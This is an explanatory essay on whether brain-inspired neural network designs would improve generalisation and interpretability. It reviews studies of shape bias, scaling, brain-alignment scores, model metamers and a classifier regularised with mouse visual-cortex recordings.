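# Would brain-inspired architectures fix the poor generalisation and weak interpretability of deep neural networks?

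## The argument and what would count as a test of it

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, and most of today's artificial intelligence runs on them. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The first layer takes in raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes each later layer as picking out patterns in what it receives and passing on a more abstract version. The network's architecture is the choice of layers and the way they connect. Training sets the weights through a procedure called backpropagation, which calculates how far the output was from the desired answer and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many such adjustments, each input produces its own pattern of activity inside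 the network, called its representation. The same term is used for the activity that a sight or sound produces in an area of the brain.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) traces the design's biological ancestry from McCulloch and Pitts, who modelled the neuron as a logical gate, through Rosenblatt, who made that model learn, to the convolutional network, an image-processing design that goes back to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. But Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra, writing in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), judges that the machinery of recent AI owes neuroscience "surprisingly little". His citation analysis suggests that much of what AI researchers still take from neuroscience is classical concepts.

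Some researchers nevertheless want to go back to the brain for more, because they think that deep networks have three lasting weaknesses.

Generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. Networks usually manage this when the new inputs resemble the old ones, but they do worse under a distribution shift, a difference in kind between training and test inputs, such as new noise, lighting or style. Zador and colleagues give the example of a medical image classifier that gets worse at a second hospital, where the scanners, patients and imaging protocols differ. Adversarial examples are a harsher case, in which someone deliberately alters an input slightly to make the network misjudge it, often with a change that a person would not notice.

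Another weakness is poor data efficiency, which means that a system needs a lot of training data to reach a given performance. Zador and colleagues write that a child learns to recognise dogs from a handful of examples, while large language models need effectively the entire internet. The comparison is loose, because recognising dogs is a much smaller job than writing English and the child has already spent a year or two looking at other things, but few people would deny that there is a gap.

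The last is weak interpretability, meaning that people have trouble explaining and predicting a network's behaviour from its internal workings, even though they can read every weight in the file. A single unit usually helps to represent many things, and each thing is spread over many units, so people learn little by inspecting units one by one. Researchers have built tools to address this, such as the sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many rarely active features that people may be able to name.

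### The argument step by step

The case for brain-like networks then runs as follows.

1. Deep networks generalise poorly, need too much data and resist explanation.
2. Their representations differ from the activity of biological brains.
3. That difference causes the failures.
4. So making the representations more brain-like would reduce the failures.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The complaint about networks, for example, may be out of date. Zador and colleagues make it more forcefully than most, yet they grant that leading language models have become impressively robust within language, and they say the remaining brittleness is in driving, robotics and industrial monitoring. They call the gaps architectural and think that scaling alone (more data, bigger networks, more computing power) is unlikely to close them. This forecast comes from a paper that also asks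 for funding for the alternative, and the obvious way to check it is to look at how ordinary networks have performed at larger scale.

Or the complaint may be fair, and the representations may not differ so much. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared vision and language models, ranging from under 10 million to over a billion weights, with brain activity and found that the better performers were generally more brain-like. If that trend holds, engineers with no knowledge of neuroscience have been making models more brain-like by accident. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) disputes that link.

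The argument depends mostly on the step from saying that deep networks differ from brains to saying that this difference causes their weaknesses. The usual evidence for that step is a correlation. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared trained vision models with brain scans of people looking at the same natural images. Models whose activity was closer to the brain's also generalised better. These models also resembled one another more, which makes the correlation harder to interpret. Perhaps the visual world pushes all competent learners, including brains, towards similar representations, in which case resembling a brain is a by-product of competence. The causation may even run the other way. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) suggests that making models more robust and adaptable could bring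 their representations closer to the brain's. A correlation across trained models cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Testing the causal claim requires changing the representations while holding everything else constant, then measuring whether generalisation improves.

Even if deep neural networks generalise poorly and are hard to interpret because they differ from brains, making them more brain-like may not be a practical remedy. The brain's representations might depend on having a body, or on years of experience that nobody can reproduce in a data centre, or a change that improves robustness might reduce accuracy elsewhere. A more brain-like network would be easier to interpret only if brains are easier to explain than networks, and neuroscientists have found brains hard to explain.

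### Better biases or more data

Sinz and colleagues (2019) state the generalisation part of the argument most fully in *Engineering a less artificial intelligence*. If two learners receive identical training data and only one copes with new situations, the difference must come from their architecture, their learning rule or something else about the learners themselves. The combined effect of these properties is the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one solution rather than another that fits the same training data.

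Some such preference is unavoidable, because many solutions always fit the training examples. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (2024) contrasts two: a learner can memorise every pair of input and correct answer, or work out how the task generates its answers. Both can score perfectly on the training examples, but only the second needs fewer examples and can apply what it has learned to a related task. *Neuromorphic Systems Design by Matching Inductive Biases to Hardware Constraints* (2020) lists several ways engineers can build in a preference: the structure of the algorithm, extra penalties during training, limits on the weights, and explicit prior beliefs in statistical models that use them.

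Sinz and colleagues argue that artificial networks have rather nonspecific biases and therefore often learn patterns that hold only in the training set. For example, a classifier that has only seen cows on grass may learn to detect the grass instead of the cow. Brains regularly cope with comparatively drastic changes in their input, so neuroscience could guide the search for better biases by supplying constraints on a network's representations and architecture. Zador and colleagues trace the brain's biases to evolution, which has shaped a genome that lays down brain areas and their overall wiring. An animal therefore has useful equipment, such as edge detectors in the visual cortex, before it learns any particular task, whereas an artificial network normally starts from random weights.

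Part of the argument is true by definition. Inductive bias means everything about a learner other than its data, so any difference that remains once the data are equal counts as inductive bias. But the argument also claims that the brain's biases suit the jobs people give to machines and that an engineer can extract them, and either claim could turn out to be wrong. Engineers outside a laboratory can also change the data, so one whose classifier fails on dark photographs can collect more of them.

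Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, build a theory on that escape and apply it to brains as well. They distinguish interpolation, which handles new cases within the range of past experience, from extrapolation, which handles cases outside it. To show the difference, they trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 300 units and about 180,600 weights, on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave. All the points lay between −5 and 5 on the horizontal axis. Inside that range, the network predicted new points as well as the true formula did. It failed between 5 and 15 and between −5 and −15, because it had fitted only the part of the curve it was trained on and had not learned the sine rule. They trained a second network, of a type that processes sequences, on waves of between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second. It could continue waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second,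 which the training set had left out, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

Hasson and colleagues then replaced the curve outside the original range with an arbitrary wandering line and retrained the first network on 30,000 points from the full range. It now predicted new points across the whole range, where the sine formula would have failed badly. They conclude that with broad enough experience, almost everything a learner meets falls inside the range it has learned from, so its inability to extrapolate matters less and less.

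On this view, brains work the same way. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds roughly 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable connections each, or about 300 million adjustable quantities, which would be surprising if brains relied on a few simple rules. Brains also receive a lot of input. A child hears several million words a year and sees everyday objects from thousands of angles. Hasson and colleagues also point to failures that people and networks share. A face-recognition network that has seen only Western faces does poorly on East Asian ones, and people show the same effect. If brains also fail outside their experience, a network's failure there is not evidence that its representations are of the wrong kind.

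The sine-wave experiment carries less than this. It shows that two small networks of standard design did not extrapolate, and it leaves open whether a different design would have. The extension to brains is an argument from resemblance. It also concedes a good deal to the other side, because Hasson and colleagues list five conditions for their sort of learning to generalise:

- the world has stable structure
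- the learner samples it densely and widely
- the learner has enough adjustable parts to encode it
- training pursues the right objective
- something restrains the fitting, so that the learner does not simply memorise noise

That restraint is itself an inductive bias, and they allow that the genome may impose exceptionally strong ones. So neither side thinks that data alone or bias alone is enough. They disagree about which should give engineers the larger gain, and this can be tested. If Sinz and colleagues are right, a network with a bias taken from the brain should outperform an ordinary network trained on the same data, especially on new kinds of test input. If Hasson and colleagues are right, such gains should be modest, and broader training data should match them.

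Hasson and colleagues reject the complaint that deep networks are opaque. They call artificial networks "glass boxes" because people write the architecture, choose the learning rule and the objective, and can inspect every weight. In their view, the networks look opaque only to someone who insists on finding short, human-readable rules inside. This is a fair point about what scientists can hope for, but it does not help a hospital that needs to know whether a classifier will fail on the next batch of scans. It also counts against making networks more brain-like as a remedy, since on their account brains contain no such rules either.

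More recent opinion has not settled the question. In October 2026 the computational neuroscientist David Sussillo, who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, discussed the two fields in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start* (2026). The magazine's summary is that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still yield new ideas for AI in the long term. Zador and colleagues want to move sooner, so that the alternatives are ready when the current approach reaches its limits, whether in three years or fifteen. The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* extends the case to safety.

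### Five things to copy

"Brain-inspired" covers any design that copies a feature of brains, and designers have copied very different features.

| Feature of the brain | What the designer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Copies the wiring of a brain area, or the order of several areas | Layers that imitate the first stages of vision |
| Neuron dynamics | Makes units behave over time as neurons do | Units that send brief pulses and otherwise stay silent |
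| Learning rule | Replaces backpropagation with something a brain could do | Connections that change according to activity on either side of them |
| Experience | Trains on what an animal or child would meet, in a similar order | Watching first, acting later |
| Recorded activity | Rewards the network for matching measurements from real neurons | An added penalty for straying from the recordings |

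A result for one row is little evidence about the others. For example, *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) surveys learning rules, on the grounds that backpropagation is biologically implausible and that standard networks struggle to build up knowledge gradually. If a better rule solved the second problem, that would be no evidence that a network also needs pulses or a copy of the visual cortex.

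The argument is about representations, but only one of the five proposed strategies, training on recorded activity, acts on them directly. The others change the architecture, the units, the learning rule or the data in the hope that more brain-like representations will follow, which may not happen. Training also shapes representations, so a network with faithfully copied wiring can still learn representations unlike a brain's if its task or data differ from the brain's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* lists architecture, training and data as separate sources of the mismatch.

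*Alignment between Brains and AI* found that, at equal performance, vision models that use the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, were slightly more brain-like in their activity than convolutional networks. Yet it is the convolutional network whose design descends directly from studies of the visual cortex, so a more brain-inspired design does not guarantee more brain-like activity. Architecture may still matter, since the same work found that language models of similar performance could differ in how brain-like they were. But those models differed in both their design and their later training, so the finding does not isolate the effect of either.

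### Measuring likeness to a brain

Researchers quantify how brain-like a network is by measuring its brain alignment, which is the similarity between its representations and recorded brain activity. They give the same inputs, usually photographs or sentences, to the network and to a person or animal whose brain activity they record. There are two common ways to compare the network's representations with the recordings.

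One is to predict the neurons. For each recorded neuron (or each small block of tissue in a brain scan) the researcher fits a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units:

predicted response = w₁ × unit₁ + w₂ × unit₂ + … 

The researcher fits the weights w on some of the images, then uses them to predict the responses to the rest. The closer the predictions come to the recordings, the higher the score.

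The other method, representational similarity analysis, compares similarity matrices. The researcher measures how similarly the network responds to each pair of images, which for 100 images gives a table of 4,950 distinct pairs, and makes a second table of the same comparisons for the brain. This avoids having to match units to neurons. If the network and the brain both respond similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a cat and a lorry, and so on for the other pairs, the tables correlate and the score is high. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) prefers this method when there are few stimuli, because fitting the first method's many weights typically takes a large sample.

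Two conventions affect the result. Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a perfect score. Researchers therefore estimate the highest score the recordings allow, called the noise ceiling, and divide the raw score by it. A raw score of 0.3 with a ceiling of 0.6 becomes 0.5. They also commonly score every layer of the network and keep only the highest value, so a model may be called brain-like because of one layer among dozens.

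Brain-Score, which appeared in 2018, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) describes it as a composite of such measures. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), it first covered still images and the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that serves object recognition, and added language regions in 2021. Two areas in that chain recur in the research: V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and IT (inferotemporal cortex), a late area that represents objects.

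Researchers disagree about how far to trust these scores. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) cites work showing that models can predict the brain about equally well with differently structured representations. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) collects further objections: prediction scores may reflect quirks of the fitting method, similarity matrices can change when the inputs are disturbed, and a network can score high while relying on different features from the brain's. A higher score therefore does not prove that a network has taken on whatever makes brains robust, and brain-like representations might still be useful even if raising the score fails to improve generalisation.

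### A fair test

It is easier to judge what a system does than how closely it resembles a brain, so any brain-inspired system should be tested on what it can do that a comparable system cannot. This requires three comparisons.

The first test should compare the system with a matched control, which differs only in lacking the brain-inspired feature. Both should have the same training data, about the same number of weights and equally careful tuning. Researchers often create such a control by ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see what it contributed. Replacing is often better than removing, because almost any added constraint can help a network a little. Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier trained to match recordings from a monkey's visual cortex gets 60 per cent of noisy photographs right, while a plain network gets 40 per cent. A third network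 is trained to match the same recordings with the photographs shuffled, so that each response is paired with the wrong picture. If it gets 57 per cent right, then 3 points of the original 20-point gain came from the information in the recordings, and the other 17 came from having a constraint of that general sort.

A gain over the control shows that the feature has an effect, but to show that it is worth using, the system must also be tested against the strongest method not inspired by the brain. For adversarial examples, the natural comparison is adversarial training, in which the network learns to resist such examples by training on them. For noise, it is training on noisy pictures. If adding noise to the training photographs gets the plain network to 75 per cent, researchers have learned something about vision from the monkey recordings but have not used them to build the better classifier.

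The last comparison needs a test distribution that differs in kind from the training data and that the designers did not have in mind when they chose the feature. A network built to withstand one sort of noise may have learned to handle only that noise, which is interpolation in Hasson and colleagues' sense. Testing it on foggy images, sketches or scans from another hospital's scanner would be more informative.

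The test needs small adjustments for data efficiency and interpretability. If a system is claimed to learn from less data, the total has to include any data used to prepare it beforehand, and the rival must get the same allowance. If a system is claimed to be interpretable, its rival should be an ordinary network analysed with a sparse autoencoder. People who have studied a network's workings then predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs, and somebody runs it to check.

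## Ordinary networks that improved through scale

If networks need brain-like representations to generalise well, then networks not designed to resemble a brain should keep failing however large they become. Image classifiers are a good way to check this, because researchers in Tübingen tested people and networks on the same kinds of distorted photograph in 2018 and again in 2021, by which time some networks had been trained on hundreds of times more pictures.

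### The failures as first measured

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known classifiers of the time, ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The experimenters degraded pictures in twelve ways, such as adding noise, blurring or rotating them, and had both people and networks sort them into 16 categories (dog, car, chair and so on). People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patterned mask. This left later visual areas little time to send signals back to earlier ones, which the networks could not do at all.

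People did better than the networks on nearly every kind of degradation. Their lead was small on low-contrast pictures and large on noisy, blurred and rotated ones. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture a bottle.

The experimenters then trained new networks on the degraded pictures. A network trained on one kind of distortion beat people on it, so the standard design could handle noise. But the skill did not carry over to other kinds of distortion. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two look much alike to people. Even a network trained on eight kinds of picture, including one of these two kinds of noise, got only 11 to 14 per cent right on the other. Guessing would have scored about 6 per cent, and a network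 trained on that noise scored above 70.

Part of the problem may have been that the networks relied more on texture than on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used software to give a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. A person still sees a cat. A ResNet-50 network assigned a 64 per cent probability to "Indian elephant" and split nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan.

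They made 1,280 such pictures and counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 96 per cent. ResNet-50 scored 22 per cent, VGG-16 scored 17 and the older AlexNet 43.

ImageNet seems to encourage this reliance on texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested a network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's shape. The correct label was still among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs, against 93 per cent for a full ResNet-50. They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the shapes roughly intact but made the textures useless. The patch network scored 10 per cent on these images. A full ResNet-50 trained on them reached a shape bias of 81 per cent. It also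 withstood every distortion tested except blur better than one trained on the original photographs, although it had trained on none of the distortions.

A network trained only on the repainted pictures was 60 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs, down from 76 per cent. Training on both collections and finishing on the ordinary one made the network slightly more accurate than the original. This improvement came from changing the training data, with no change to the architecture and no use of brain recordings. The aim of favouring shape did come partly from research on people, who rely on shape more than on any other cue when they recognise objects.

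### More pictures and larger models

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and the cats with elephant skin. They also collected 85,120 answers from 90 people for comparison. The best networks now matched or beat people on most of the sets.

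The largest gains came from bigger training sets. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did far better than similar networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. A vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures exceeded people's average accuracy, and a network called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, exceeded it by a wide margin. People again had only a fifth of a second per picture and might have done better with more time. These results are also little evidence of data efficiency, since the networks improved by training on more data.

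This is roughly what Hasson and colleagues would predict, but such broad training also makes the test harder to interpret, because nobody can say exactly which test inputs are new to the network. OpenAI trained CLIP, one of the strongest networks, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP was unlikely to have seen many of the exact distortions in the test, but likely to have seen plenty of greyscale and low-contrast pictures.

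The 2021 experiments tested self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels. Some researchers had hoped this kind of learning would bring machines closer to human vision, because people also learn without a label for every object. Three versions of one such network, SimCLR, did stand out on noisy and low-contrast pictures, but the gain came from the cropping, recolouring and blurring of pictures during SimCLR's training. SimCLR had no advantage over networks trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way.

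Networks trained more strongly against adversarial examples had a higher, more human-like shape bias but coped worse with random distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees caused a 50 per cent drop in accuracy.

Shape bias also rose with scale. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), from a Google team, describes a network of 22 billion weights trained on about 4 billion pictures. The network's best version reached a shape bias of 87 per cent, the highest on record at the time, when most vision networks scored between 20 and 30. It also got 84 per cent right on a standard set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, where a much smaller vision transformer got 70.

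The trend has exceptions. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) compared two CLIP-type networks with 5 billion and 8 billion weights. The larger one was more accurate but had a clearly lower shape bias. Scaling up a network does not reliably make its vision more like people's, even when it improves accuracy.

### The failures that remain

Matching people's accuracy did not mean making people's mistakes. To compare mistakes, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues counted how often a person and a network were both right or both wrong about the same picture, then corrected for luck:

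error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement matters because two classifiers that are each right 95 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5 per cent of pictures even if their errors are independent. After this correction, networks of very different designs made similar errors to one another, while people made similar errors to other people. The more robust networks came closer to the human pattern on five of the 17 sets, among them sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, but not on the other 12.

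Shared training data may explain why networks make similar errors. Two very different architectures trained on the same pictures agreed more about which images were hard than did two copies of one architecture trained on different pictures. People find unfamiliar errors harder to foresee, even if those errors are no more frequent, and so find it harder to decide when to trust a classifier.

Networks also still use the wrong evidence. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre used ClickMe, an online game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that help in recognising it. They compared the resulting maps with the parts that affect a network's decision. Above a certain level of accuracy, better networks matched the human maps less well, and some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. Yet out of several hundred public models,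 111 were as accurate as people on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet, and four were more accurate. A watermark is good evidence only while the test photographs come from the same places as the training photographs.

Scale has not made adversarial training unnecessary either. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to resist adversarial examples. The noise and sketch tests of 2021 did not include such deliberate attacks, so success on them does not show that a network can resist them.

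The complaint about language models has become outdated faster. In 2025, Linsley, Feng and Serre wrote that GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 2 struggled with problems that people find trivial. Newer models have since replaced all three, and even Zador and colleagues think the remaining brittleness is mostly outside language.

Results in mathematics also count against the blanket claim that deep networks generalise poorly. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils whose problems are new each year. The network in AlphaProof did not work alone, because the system paired a language model with a search for proofs that a computer could check. Hasson and colleagues might reply that the individual steps resembled mathematics the systems had trained on. They may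 be right, but then interpolation can do much more than the word suggests. Success at the Olympiad does not show whether networks can cope with foggy roads, but critics who say that networks generalise poorly now need to specify the domain and the kind of shift they mean.

### Whether more brain-like networks generalise better

These improvements didn't come from copying the brain, but they might have made networks more brain-like by accident. For some years this seemed to be happening, because as classifiers became more accurate on ImageNet, their activity also better predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' IT, the late visual area that represents objects.

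*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) found that this relationship had reversed. The study tested 135 networks against recordings of neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey had looked at 14 photographs, which the experimenters shifted so that the neurons responded to one part of the picture after another. The more accurate networks generally predicted these responses less well. One network with 85 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted them no better than a much smaller one with 74 per cent. The most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, while the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that tend to appear near faces.

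Fourteen photographs per animal is very few, and the neurons came from patches of cortex that respond most strongly to faces. But the same reversal appeared in three other sets of IT recordings on the Brain-Score benchmark. In the 2025 follow-up, Linsley, Feng and Serre put the turning point at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best models explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

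Public models differ from one another in size, data, design and training all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the number of weights and the number of pictures separately. They measured two kinds of likeness. Neural alignment is how well a network's activity predicts recordings from V1, IT and two areas in between. Behavioural alignment is how closely the network's confusions between objects match those of primates. If C is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves that best fitted their results were:

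neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

As C grows, the second term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so neural alignment can never pass 0.48, while behavioural alignment keeps creeping towards a perfect 1. Putting numbers into the formulas gives:

| Operations used in training | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
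| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Within that range, behavioural alignment kept rising with accuracy after neural alignment had levelled off, so the networks confused objects in increasingly primate-like ways. Linsley and colleagues instead found that neural alignment declined, and the difference may come from the choice of models or recordings. In both studies, networks got better at recognising objects without matching neural recordings more closely.

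The same experiments help address whether networks need better biases or more data. Convolutional networks, whose design descends from studies of the visual cortex, had fairly high neural alignment even before training. CORnet-S, which has loops that feed activity back into earlier processing as the cortex does, did especially well with few pictures, but the other designs caught up as the number of pictures grew. Extra computing helped most when the bulk of it went to data, with the number of pictures growing roughly as C^0.7 and the number of weights as C^0.3, where C is the amount of computing. So a bias borrowed from the brain helped when data was scarce but made little difference when it was plentiful, at least on this measure.

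The correlation between brain alignment and generalisation in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* suggests the opposite. Yu and colleagues measured generalisation as accuracy on ImageNet's test photographs, which resemble its training photographs. This is easier than generalising under a distribution shift. The correlation was clear in later visual areas, such as one that responds to bodies, but was not statistically significant in V1.

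They trace the pattern to a geometric property, local intrinsic dimension. Take the activity that one picture produces and find the K most similar patterns of activity that other pictures produce. If T₁ is the distance to the nearest of these neighbours, T₂ the distance to the next, and so on out to T_K, then:

local dimension = 1 ÷ average of log(T_K ÷ T_j)

where the average runs over all the neighbours except the furthest. When activity can vary in many independent directions, most neighbours lie almost as far away as the furthest one, so the logarithms are small and the dimension is large. When it varies in only a few directions, the distances are more spread out and the dimension is low. Networks with low local dimension were more accurate, closer to the brain scans and more like one another.

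The conflict with the monkey results may be smaller than it looks. Yu and colleagues used scans of people, in which each measurement pools a great many neurons, and most of their networks came from a single family, ConvNeXt. More importantly, they found that networks that were larger or trained on more data had higher accuracy, higher brain alignment and lower local dimension. Scale could therefore explain why accuracy and alignment are correlated. If extra data improves each by a separate route, the two will rise together across networks trained on different amounts of data, even if pushing a network towards brain activity would do nothing for its accuracy.

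Bok and colleagues tested the reverse direction, whether making a network more robust improves its alignment with the brain. They trained a simple decoder to translate brain scans into CLIP's representations of the pictures that people were viewing, then replaced ordinary CLIP with adversarially trained versions, keeping the architecture and decoding method the same. The match improved, and the best version picked out the right picture about 13 per cent more often than ordinary CLIP. The match between similarity matrices, which needs no decoder, also improved, so the gain was probably not just a result of the retrained representations being easier to predict. The monkey recordings give less support. Linsley and colleagues tested 135 networks, including 15 trained to resist noise or adversarial examples, and this training made no difference to how well the networks predicted IT.

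Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues also ran an experiment that raised alignment on purpose. They trained six networks on ImageNet with a second penalty, which they call the neural harmonizer:

total penalty = classification error + λ × mismatch with the human maps

The maps came from ClickMe and covered about 200,000 pictures, and λ sets how much weight they get. These networks predicted IT better than any of the others, and the method had already brought networks closer to human perception without loss of accuracy. So the trade-off between accuracy and likeness to IT is not inevitable. In the follow-up, harmonised networks also responded to adversarial attacks in a more human way, which is some encouragement for the brain-like programme. But the maps show which parts of a picture people find useful, so any gain in robustness might come from steering networks away from backgrounds, with the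 closer match to neurons as a side effect. A natural control would be to train networks with maps paired with the wrong pictures.

Another reason for caution about all of these correlations is that an untrained network, which has learned nothing about objects, can sometimes predict brain responses about as well as a trained one. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* found this in some cases when it compared trained networks with copies that still had their random starting weights, using scans of eight people's early and intermediate visual areas. The trained and untrained networks captured different parts of the brain's response, which a single score does not show.

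### Pictures that only a network finds alike

Experiments based on metamers give firmer evidence that networks and people represent things differently. The idea comes from colour vision, where metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look identical. Such pairs show which differences a visual system ignores.

Feather and colleagues (2023) built metamers for networks. They recorded the activity that a natural picture produced in one layer of a network, then adjusted an artificial picture until it produced almost the same activity in that layer. The later layers therefore respond to both pictures in almost the same way. If people ignored the same differences between the pictures, they would recognise the same object in both.

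*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Feather and colleagues generated metamers from more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People could still recognise some of the metamers from early layers, but those from late layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than chance. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds. Feather and colleagues tried several remedies, including training on repainted pictures, self-supervised learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training helped most, but none closed the gap between the networks and people.

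Later work suggests that much of the mismatch is specific to each network, and that what networks have in common is closer to human vision than any one network is. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late-layer metamers of a single network are unrecognisable, but found that metamers generated to match several networks at once could look natural.

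The results also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked for pictures that differ as much as possible from the original while leaving a network's response nearly unchanged. Other networks classified these pictures far better than late-layer metamers, even though the pictures differed more from the original. A network evidently treats a large and varied set of pictures as equivalent, only some of which look like noise. The noise-like pictures still count against the view that networks see as people do, since no person would mistake a patch of noise for a cat.

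Metamers are therefore evidence that networks and people represent images differently, but they are much weaker evidence that this difference causes poor generalisation. Researchers have to construct metamers from a network's own activity, and ordinary photography does not produce them. People cannot recognise the late-layer metamers of the ResNet-50 design, yet in 2018 a network of that design beat people on noisy pictures after training on the same noise.

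## Training image classifiers to match recordings from visual cortex

The most direct way to test whether brain-like representations improve generalisation is to train two copies of a network on the same pictures, push one copy's representations towards activity recorded in an animal's brain, and compare how well both copies classify altered pictures. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, did this with recordings from mice. Regularising a network means adding a penalty during training that favours some solutions over others, so their method gives the network an inductive bias. Several of them had also written *Engineering a less artificial intelligence*, which argues that neuroscience should supply such biases.

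### Turning mouse recordings into a penalty

The mice ran on a treadmill with their heads fixed in place while greyscale photographs appeared in front of them for half a second each. A microscope recorded the activity of about 8,000 V1 neurons at a time. In each session a mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each. The repeats showed how much each neuron's response varied when the picture stayed the same.

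Neurons' responses to the same photograph varied a great deal, partly because mice move their eyes and change speed. Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to predict every neuron's response from the photograph, the position and size of the pupil, and the running speed, then used its predictions in place of the recordings. To check this, they took the photographs that had been shown repeatedly and measured how similar the responses to each pair were, averaged over all showings. Similarities from single showings correlated with these averages at 0.39, while similarities from the predictions correlated at 0.73.

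Li and colleagues then made a table of similarities between the 5,000 photographs, covering about 12.5 million pairs, as in representational similarity analysis. Each photograph had a list of predicted responses, one per neuron, and they subtracted the average list from each. The similarity of two photographs was the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the neurons respond in the same pattern, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. They gave reliable neurons more weight than noisy ones and averaged the similarities over eight sessions.

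The classifier was ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and it learned to sort grey versions of the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories. Each training step used a batch of these pictures and then a batch of photograph pairs from the mouse experiment. Training reduced the total

L = L_task + α × L_similarity

where L_task is the ordinary classification error and α sets how much the match with the mouse counts. For one pair of photographs, the second term is

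L_similarity = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_neural)]²

where S_network is the pair's similarity in the classifier and S_neural its similarity in the mouse.

Suppose a pair of photographs has a similarity of 0.2 in the classifier and 0.8 in the mouse's visual cortex. The arctanh values are about 0.203 and 1.099, and squaring their difference of 0.896 gives a penalty of about 0.80. Training lowers the penalty by making the classifier respond more similarly to the two photographs. Because arctanh stretches the ends of the scale, errors on very similar pictures are penalised more. The penalty is about 0.14 if the classifier gives 0.8 when the mouse's value is 0.9, but about 0.01 if it gives 0.2 when the mouse's value is 0.3.

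Nobody knows which layer of a classifier corresponds to V1, so the method lets training divide the penalty among five layers. Training usually put nearly all of it on one fairly early layer, so the rest of the network could develop in whatever way suited classification.

### How much the mouse data helped

At the highest level of random noise, the classifier with the mouse penalty was right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the same classifier without it and 10 per cent for guessing. Neither classifier had trained on noisy pictures, so the penalty improved accuracy under a distribution shift. It reduced accuracy on clean pictures only slightly.

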